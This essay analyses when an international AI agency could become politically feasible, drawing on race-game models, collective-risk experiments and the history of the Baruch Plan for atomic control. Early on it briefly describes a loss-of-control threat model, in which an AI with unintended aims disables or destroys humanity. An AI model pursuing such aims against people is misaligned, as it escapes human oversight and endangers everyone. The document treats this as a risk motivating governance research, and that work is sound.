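# When an International AI Agency Becomes Politically Feasible: Belief in Catastrophic Risk and the Lessons of Earlier Technologies

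## What an international AI agency is and what would make it feasible

An international AI agency would be a standing body that states set up and give some authority over advanced artificial intelligence. It might write safety standards, inspect the data centres where companies train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), or decide who may train such models. No worldwide body yet has binding powers of this kind, which member states would be legally required to respect. Researchers have published dozens of designs, and world leaders called for an international institution in 2026. But the countries that lead in AI would have to consent, and people disagree about what could bring them to do so.

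One popular view is that states hold back because they do not yet accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a binding agency becomes possible once enough experts, citizens and leaders do. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts this most bluntly. Its page titled *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* answers "Not if they understand the threat", because leaders who expected a superintelligent machine to kill them and their children would have no reason to race towards it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is more guarded. It proposes a halt led by the United States and China, admits that the political will for it does not exist, and expects other countries to sign once they understand the risks better. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier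 AI* (Finke, 2026) offers a precedent from nuclear weapons, where governments that feared nuclear war accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or as an intrusion on sovereignty.

"Catastrophic AI risk" here means the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or permanently takes decisions out of human hands. It covers misuse as well as loss of control. People might use AI to design a biological weapon or mount cyberattacks on a huge scale. Scher and colleagues add that AI could lead to war, if it undermined nuclear deterrence and gave some state a reason to strike first, or to a police state that surveillance and propaganda make very hard to remove. They worry most about loss of control. An automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets a modern model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody can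 reliably tell from those weights what the system will do in a situation unlike its training. A system far more capable than people, with aims its makers never intended, might disable humanity deliberately or destroy it as a side effect of doing something else.

### Four kinds of body

How much belief an agency needs must depend on how much its members give up, and on that the proposals differ enormously.

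A scientific panel would require the least of states, because it would assess evidence and have no power to give orders. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. AI has no comparable body of research on future risks. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals, reports a further objection: the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessment, and a panel on AI would have much less earlier work to build on.

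Another model is a standard-setter that reviews governments. The Financial Action Task Force writes rules against money laundering, then examines whether countries have adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. It leaves the supervision of individual banks to national regulators. Ho and colleagues point out that many states outside the organisation follow its standards anyway because they think it serves them. Where self-interest is too weak, making market access conditional on meeting the standards can help persuade states to comply. States already close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the UN's civil aviation body, and they could treat AI products from uncertified countries in a similar way.

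An inspectorate visits sites to check that states are complying with the rules. The IAEA, for example, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An international AI inspectorate would inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect consensus to become harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

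The most powerful kind of agency owns or licenses the dangerous activity. The few existing examples are small. The closest is probably the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, through which an international body holds sensitive material itself but has no control over anyone else's fuel. The Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed after the Second World War would have gone much further, but it was never created.

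Founding a new organisation may not be the easiest way to achieve any of these. *International AI Institutions* reports that states in general are increasingly extending old norms and adapting old bodies, and that the United States is increasingly using nonbinding agreements instead of treaties. People who model a proposal on an organisation from the 1950s can easily overlook these changes.

### What "feasible" means

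*Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, roughly defines a state of affairs as feasible if we could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* argues that for practical politics feasibility should be a matter of degree, and expresses it as a conditional probability, P(O | max A), the chance of outcome O given the best action open to some agent. Because the formula assumes that the agent tries, the agent's own reluctance doesn't make an outcome less feasible for that agent, but everybody else's reluctance does, as one of the "soft constraints" on success. The same international AI agency can therefore be fairly feasible for Washington and nearly out of reach for a small country that can only try to persuade others. If belief in catastrophic risk affects feasibility at all, it would do so through the motivation of the other parties.

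A binding agency created by treaty is politically feasible when each state whose consent it needs prefers it to that state's best alternative, and when each government can win approval for it at home. The second condition comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a game on two boards, one with foreign counterparts and the other with parliamentarians, domestic agencies and interest groups. He calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Approval may be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds that the US Senate requires for treaties, but it need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Putnam also distinguishes a government that breaks its word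 for advantage from one that cannot deliver what it honestly promised. Greater fear of AI might stop a leader from wanting to cheat without giving that leader enough support at home to ratify the agreement.

Whether a treaty is desirable is a separate question from whether it is feasible, and a belief in danger is not enough to make one desirable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the case for a ban and finds that, beyond the claim that "building it causes catastrophe", supporters must also establish that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. A government could accept the danger and still prefer domestic licensing, or prefer to wait.

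Technical workability is also distinct from political feasibility, though discussions of AI treaties often confuse the two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of many ways to check compliance. A "high" rating means that no major technological hurdle is known, and a "medium" rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce the missing innovation in a year. All the ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the study calls a very optimistic assumption. They are useful estimates of what engineers could do once governments had decided to act.

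### Who has to believe, and what

"People now believe that AI could be catastrophic" may refer to experts, the public or leaders. Experts can make a danger credible and explain how it would happen, but they don't sign international agreements. The public matters mainly through domestic approval, and matters less where governments can ignore it. Leaders decide whether to negotiate, and they listen to generals and finance ministers as well as scientists.

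Experts' belief in catastrophic risk can be mistaken for governments' belief. Finke assumes that the signatories of an AI agreement would see the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. Part of the support for this is a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, which is evidence of what experts believe. Finke also argues that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably share this view, which is plausible but takes their willingness for granted. Some technical work also starts by assuming concern about the risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets aside cases of low concern, reasonably, because nobody would then make a serious effort to coordinate. Work that makes this assumption can show what frightened governments might do, but it cannot show that fear is enough to produce an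 agreement.

The content of the belief matters at least as much. A leader may believe that the danger is large, that it would also harm whoever wins the race, or that a rival's restraint can be verified, and may believe any one of these without the others.

A leader can believe that AI is very dangerous and still race to build it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that a state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Its website replies that these odds are wrong and that building superintelligence would simply be global suicide. The argument therefore requires leaders to believe something much stronger than "AI is dangerous". A leader who mainly fears a rival armed with AI also thinks the danger is large, but may conclude that the safest course is to get there first. In the online discussion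 of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, one participant remarks that awareness of AI's power among leading politicians could help a treaty but could also increase the risk.

States also need confidence that compliance can be checked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that are nearly level in AI. In some cases, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will sprint to a risky victory. Learning more about the danger would not show either government what the other is doing.

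### The transparency-security trade-off

States seldom agree to inspection, even though it looks like the obvious remedy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

In their model one state might arm in secret while another watches, and the watcher can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. A deal that relies only on the watcher's own spies and satellites can hold if

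δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, G is how much better success is than being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides arming and conflict. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the new weapon appears or because monitoring catches the unfinished effort, which happens with probability τ. Promises of restraint are therefore not credible if τ is below some minimum.

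If spies and satellites cannot bring τ up to the floor, the arming state can raise it by letting inspectors in. But τ also has a ceiling, above which the inspecting side would do better to attack or arm, using what it has learned, than to keep the deal. Agreement is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no ceiling, and in the model some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

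In the 1990s, Iraq would not accept as much access as inspectors needed to verify that it had disarmed. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not clear Iraq without visiting both, while the United States was helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though, as investigators later found, it had no such weapons left. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, negotiators did find a level of access that was both sufficient and acceptable. The Americans first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept this on their own soil. They settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

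Coe and Vaynman say that domestic politics troubles arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe. That seems too strong for AI. Their model treats arming purely as a cost, and they acknowledge in a note that it leaves out limits that sacrifice civilian value, which is most of AI's attraction. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from this dilemma, in which states want to curb a military competition without losing useful civilian technology. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both sides must be open to some deal before its enforcement is worth discussing.

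Training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips in large facilities, which reduces how much inspection an agency would need. But the same chips also serve ordinary commerce, and inspectors may come close to trade or military secrets, so states will accept less inspection. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring could examine large training runs without revealing secrets. It might, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage.

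### Focusing events

Belief and inspection take time to build, but political attention tends to arrive suddenly. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws officials' attention to a neglected problem. In his account, three streams run more or less independently: problems competing for notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. Change becomes possible when the streams meet, during brief periods that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls "policy windows".

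Thomas Birkland later defined the idea precisely enough to measure it. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), his "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. He calls such events "potential" because many disasters change nothing. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) likewise finds that groups often work to contain an issue after an event as well as to expand it.

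Slow disasters affect policy differently from sudden ones. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's definition because it built up over time and experts had expected something like it. It dominated the agenda in Congress and the press, but by early 2021 it had not produced robust lessons for similar hazards. AI could cause sudden harm that fits the definition, such as a single spectacular cyberattack, or slow harm that does not, such as a gradual surrender of decisions to machines. Most of this research also concerns domestic policy, largely American, whereas a treaty needs policy windows to open in several countries at about the same time. Scher and colleagues conclude that measures must be ready for negotiation before leaders are ready to negotiate.

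### Six conditions

Earlier technologies have caused alarm many times, and in some cases the alarm led to an institution. Six conditions are worth looking for in each episode of alarm.

1. Leaders believe in a shared danger. The people who can sign think that the harm would reach their own country even if it came out ahead. Expert warnings and opinion polls are only indirect evidence of this.
2. States can check compliance at a bearable cost to secrecy, whether with their own satellites and spies or through inspections that reveal little else.
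3. Each leading power gains, by comparison with what it could realistically get without the agreement. A benefit to the world as a whole is not enough.
4. The affected industry can live with the rules, because it has substitutes, receives compensation, or would face something worse otherwise.
5. Leaders can obtain approval at home, from a legislature, a ruling party or the armed forces.
6. A text and a body are ready when attention comes, so that negotiators do not have to invent them while the window closes.

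## How belief in a shared catastrophe changes incentives

Belief in a shared danger matters to an agreement because it changes what each leading power expects to gain by racing. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Two states each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 3. Racing can also end in a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by 100, whoever caused it. Its probability is p if one state races and 1.2p if both do.

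| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 4; B: 4 | A: −100p; B: 10 − 100p |
| **A races** | A: 10 − 100p; B: −100p | A: 3 − 120p; B: 3 − 120p |

The extra fifth in 1.2p reflects the idea that competition makes the same technology more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race pushes states to shift resources from research on controlling AI to making it more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the example is useful only for showing how incentives change.

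If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by also holding back and 10 − 100p by racing, so racing is better only if p is below 0.06. If the rival races, the state gets −100p by holding back, since the catastrophe also strikes states that didn't race, and 3 − 120p by racing. Racing is then better only if p is below 0.15.

Below 6 per cent, each state does best by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Between 6 and 15 per cent, each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. Above 15 per cent, each state holds back without a treaty, even if its rival races.

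An agency that could only verify compliance would therefore be most useful in the middle range. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would still be tempted to race even if it had proof that its rival was holding back. The agency would also need to impose a penalty, which in this example must be greater than 6 − 100p, or 4 if states put the risk at 2 per cent and 1 if they put it at 5 per cent. So as states come to believe the danger is greater, a weak agency can become workable some time before an agreement becomes self-enforcing.

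Verification need not be perfect in the middle range either. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above

(3 − 20p) / (80p − 3)

At a risk of 7 per cent, this comes to 62 per cent. It falls to 20 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent, and to about 2 per cent at a risk of 14 per cent. Katzke and Futerman make the same argument in general terms. The more states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less sure they have to be of each other, so even verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

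However, the trust a state needs also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If that payoff falls from 0 to −10, a state that sees a 10 per cent risk must be 73 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, rather than 20 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and being left behind would be worst in that case. That assumption makes their confidence in imperfect verification look less secure than they suggest.

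They also give an example in which a frightened state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States believes that if it builds one, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival goes ahead. To change that decision, it would need more confidence in Chinese restraint or a much higher estimate of the risk of losing control.

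### Unequal beliefs and a bigger prize

So far both states have shared one estimate of the risk. Suppose instead that state A believes p is 2 per cent, state B believes it is 10 per cent, and each knows what the other believes. A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did too, but it expects A to race. By B's estimate, it then gets −9 from racing and −10 from holding back, so it also races. B believes this outcome is 13 worse than mutual restraint.

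Inspectors could not solve B's problem, because B has no doubt about what A is doing. More alarm in B would not help much either, because if B put the risk above 15 per cent, it would hold back while A kept racing. An agreement between the two therefore depends on what the less worried state believes about the risk.

A treaty is still possible despite their disagreement. Even A values mutual restraint at 4 and a mutual race at only 0.6. It races because it could do better still by racing alone, so a penalty worth more than 4 would be enough to keep it in the treaty. But it would be hard to get A to accept a body with the power to impose that penalty when A thinks the danger is small.

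A bigger prize can bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states believe that the risk is 10 per cent, which put them in the assurance game, but also believe that racing alone would bring 20 instead of 10. After subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe, racing alone is now worth 10, well above the 4 from mutual restraint. A state now needs to believe in a risk of 16 per cent, rather than 6, before it will hold back alongside a rival that does the same, and there is no longer a range of beliefs in which verification alone could sustain an agreement.

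People tend to acquire the two beliefs together, because if an AI system could overpower humanity, a state that controlled one could presumably overpower its rivals. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes a 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this reasoning to argue against a safety treaty. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake, and that being months behind could mean being behind for good.

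The essay replies that the ratio of the two stakes decides the matter. If losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The fear of losing to a rival does not affect this threshold. In the two-state example, too, that fear raises only the amount of trust required. The arithmetic is right, but leaders would also have to believe the ratio. One reader objected in the comments that a person in power might see rapid AI progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. Such a leader could accept every warning about the risk and still value the prize very highly.

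### What published race models find

The best-known formal model is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model as a race in which each competitor i has a capability cᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. The competitor with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins, so everyone has a reason to cut safety, and each cut gives the others a reason to cut theirs. If a disaster occurs, every competitor gets a payoff of zero.

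*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* disputes the last assumption, that losing control of AI can be no worse than submitting to a rival. Its own model allows catastrophe to be any number of times as bad as a safe win is good, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, its formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state will pause while its rival races only if catastrophe is nearly 9 times as bad. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the threshold for a stable mutual pause falls to about 0.8. In another case, the leading state would pause while the laggard would race to try to overtake it, so two states may act differently even if they agree about the danger.

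Armstrong and his co-authors also found that competitors who know too much about one another's progress are more likely to cause a disaster. This adds to the transparency-security trade-off, because inspectors who check compliance may also learn how far ahead or behind a rival is.

Robert Trager and co-authors have applied race models to international politics. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model (2022) combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of patent races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects how much states invest in safety. In their model, as in Armstrong's and that of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. An agreement to share the benefits of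 AI might therefore produce some of the restraint that fear of catastrophe is supposed to produce.

The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game is quite robust. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a very similar one for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In their model the first country to develop general AI gets A, the second gets B, and acceleration by either imposes a cost c on both. A country that holds back against an accelerating rival still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

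(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as the assurance game, if c is larger. They stress that the assessment of risk must be shared, and that countries can act on it only if they have ways to verify each other's commitments.

In the RAND model, no level of risk makes a country hold back alone, since the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The 15 per cent threshold in the two-state example depends on the assumption that a second racer adds to the risk. If a second racer adds a tenth to the risk instead of a fifth, the threshold doubles to 30 per cent. If it adds nothing, there is no threshold, because a state that holds back gives up its share of the prize and gains no safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and describes a "fatalistic equilibrium" in which players race however large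 the catastrophe would be. That is a plausible description of a government convinced that somebody will build the dangerous system anyway. Such a government does not believe its own restraint would make a difference, and warnings about the size of the danger will not persuade it otherwise.

Single-choice games leave out time, but states can watch one another and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a continuous race between two firms and find the same three regions. Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard is, roughly, the constant risk of disaster that would give racing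 the same value it actually has. If this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain lasting restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, it is no longer an equilibrium for each firm to race regardless of what its rival does. Between these thresholds, both racing and restraint are possible.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, so its rival learns of any cheating only after a delay. Restraint fails at low risk and can last at high risk, regardless of the length of the delay. In between, it lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheat build a bigger lead before the other firm reacts. This supports the conclusion that verification matters most when firms believe the risk is intermediate. The players are profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United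 States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), complicates the case for transparency. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if the other did. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. In addition to monitoring, negotiators could agree on a treaty that sets a common stopping date, which might avoid this problem.

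Almost all these models have two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that beyond a critical number of competitors, firms race even though they expect achieving general AI to leave them worse off. If states behave the same way, an agreement would be easier to reach while few of them can build frontier AI.

### What happens when people play such games

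Several economists and biologists have tested whether fear of a shared loss makes people cooperate, usually with climate change in mind. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the original experiment in 2008, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its design. Six players started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could each put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

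If every player gives an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps the remaining €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and only €4 when it is 90 per cent. The players therefore had a strong financial reason to meet the target only in the 90 per cent version. They did give more when the risk was high, but even at 90 per cent only about half the groups succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups in the experiment missed the target by a small margin, which means they gave nearly the full amount and still risked losing the money they had left.

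This happened even though the players knew the exact probability of loss and saw, before each decision, what everyone had contributed in the previous round. Belief in the danger and information about the other players' contributions were not enough for half the groups to succeed.

Later experiments varied the conditions. *Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90 per cent version and compared it with groups whose members started with anything from €20 to €60. It found that inequality led to an unfair division of the effort. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* let players tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, by helping cooperative players persist when their group had fallen behind. Determined free riders did not change their behaviour. The study concludes that climate negotiators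 may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics, which is some evidence against a strategy that depends on convincing everyone first.

Players in the Milinski game knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avert the catastrophe. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens without that certainty in experiments published in 2012 and 2014. When players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it turned the problem into one of coordination, and groups usually solved it. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference. But uncertainty about where the threshold lay brought back the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. The 2014 experiment varied this uncertainty and found a dividing line, below which groups often succeeded and above which they were almost certain to fail.

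Simple arithmetic explains the collapse. Suppose that ten players must together contribute 150 units to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each of them €15, and that each unit costs its giver €1. If the others have given 149, the last unit saves its giver €15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but 15 cents to the person paying for it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that the collapse recurs across several experiments, although even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all.

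AI is much closer to the uncertain case. Nobody can say at what level of capability a system would escape human control, so a government could accept that the catastrophe would be enormous and still regard its own next model as a small addition to the risk. Negotiators could make cheating easier to define by writing a capability threshold into a treaty, meaning a level of AI ability or computing power at which duties begin. But crossing that threshold would not by itself cause a catastrophe, so it would not deter governments as strongly as a known danger point would.

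We cannot use these experiments to estimate how likely governments are to cooperate. Volunteers stood to lose about €40 that an experimenter had given them, and nobody had to persuade them that the stated probability was true. They had no voters, generals or companies to satisfy. They also lacked some of the advantages states have, such as years to negotiate and the ability to sign treaties and impose sanctions. The experiments are more useful for testing the popular view that disbelief is what prevents agreement, because cooperation failed among people who had no reason to doubt the danger.

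Exercises about AI itself are fewer, and they suggest that rivalry can matter more than the level of risk. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 war game about a race to radically transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose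 with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Neither raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose Unsafe. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect. A player also lost nothing when a reckless rival suffered a setback, so the experiment tested the fear of falling behind without the shared catastrophe that is supposed to counteract it.

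## The Baruch Plan and the failure of atomic control, 1944 to 1949

The atomic bomb put governments in a race, and between 1944 and 1949 many scientists and officials came to believe that nuclear war could destroy cities in every major country. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs in stages and to place the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international authority, an unusual offer from a country with a monopoly on a weapon. The Soviet Union refused the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949.

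### Bohr's appeals and the scientists' movement

In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, and to begin talks on international control. He warned that an arms race would otherwise follow the war, but he did not specify how control would work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but he had only made the president wonder whether he was a security risk. Churchill thought that Bohr's discussions with Soviet citizens put him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

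In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, advised Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science freely and set up international inspections. Stimson took longer to reach a similar view, and at first hoped to trade atomic information for more liberal government in the Soviet Union. In September 1945, just before he retired, he instead proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bombs it had. The proposal included no safeguards, and some people at the cabinet meeting thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

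Secrecy kept this discussion within a small circle until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Manhattan Project scientists then began to campaign publicly for international control. They formed associations and gave speeches and interviews, and about thirty of them went to Washington between October and December to lobby. They argued that there was no "atomic secret" to protect, because the basic science was already public and the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years. Most people continued to believe there was a secret. The scientists also spent much of 1946 fighting to keep the military from controlling atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plans.

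Governments still moved quickly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the first steps to a joint declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and in January 1946 the General Assembly voted unanimously to create it. The Soviet delegation supported the resolution "wholeheartedly", according to *U.N.O. and Atomic Energy*, a contemporary newspaper report (Papers Past).

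### American opinion in 1945 and 1946

The bomb awed most Americans but did not frighten them very much. In mid-August 1945, 85 per cent approved of using it on Japanese cities and 10 per cent disapproved, according to Gallup (2005). *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2020) reports that a few weeks later 69 per cent said developing the bomb was a good thing. That figure later fell to 55 per cent. But support for continuing to manufacture bombs meanwhile grew from 61 per cent in May 1946 to 70 per cent, according to Time.

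Public support for international control depended heavily on what was proposed, and a pledge was much more popular than an institution. Zaidi and Dafoe cite polls from October 1945 in which only 17 per cent supported control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the great powers and others to agree that atomic bombs "should never be used as a war weapon". In September, about 70 per cent had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

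Eberhart (1947) reported on longer interviews from the summer of 1946, which help to explain these answers. When asked how long it would be "before the other countries are able to make the atomic bomb", only 2 per cent said never and 5 per cent said ten years or "a long time". The interviewers also asked how worried Americans in general were about the bomb, and then how worried the respondents were themselves. Half said they were not worried at all, and only a quarter said they were worried. Most of the unworried said that they could do nothing about the danger, or that it was the government's job. Few thought there was no danger.

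A third of the people in Eberhart's survey could not say what the United Nations was for. The rest overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, mostly because they thought this meant giving the secret to foreigners, even though many of them had just said that foreigners would soon have the bomb anyway.

In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) compared more than 500 polls with American decisions on arms control. He concluded that majorities of 60 to 69 per cent can prevail even against powerful bureaucracies, and that opponents hardly dare to challenge majorities of 70 per cent or more. By that standard, President Truman faced strong pressure to seek some kind of agreement and at least equally strong pressure not to share the secret of the bomb. He could satisfy both by proposing international control on terms that required little of the United States at the start.

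### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, in January 1946. It relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only physicist among them. He taught the others about atomic energy and drafted most of the plan. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed a UN body called the Atomic Development Authority.

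*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* dismisses a simple agreement to outlaw atomic weapons as unrealistic, and holds that international inspection would not make such an agreement secure. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. If states may own these plants, inspectors have to establish what each one is for, and its owner can convert it to bomb production if the agreement collapses. If only the proposed international Authority may own them, finding a national plant is enough to prove a violation. The report's consultants also thought that an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes their view that the agency should be "in the very forefront of technical competence".

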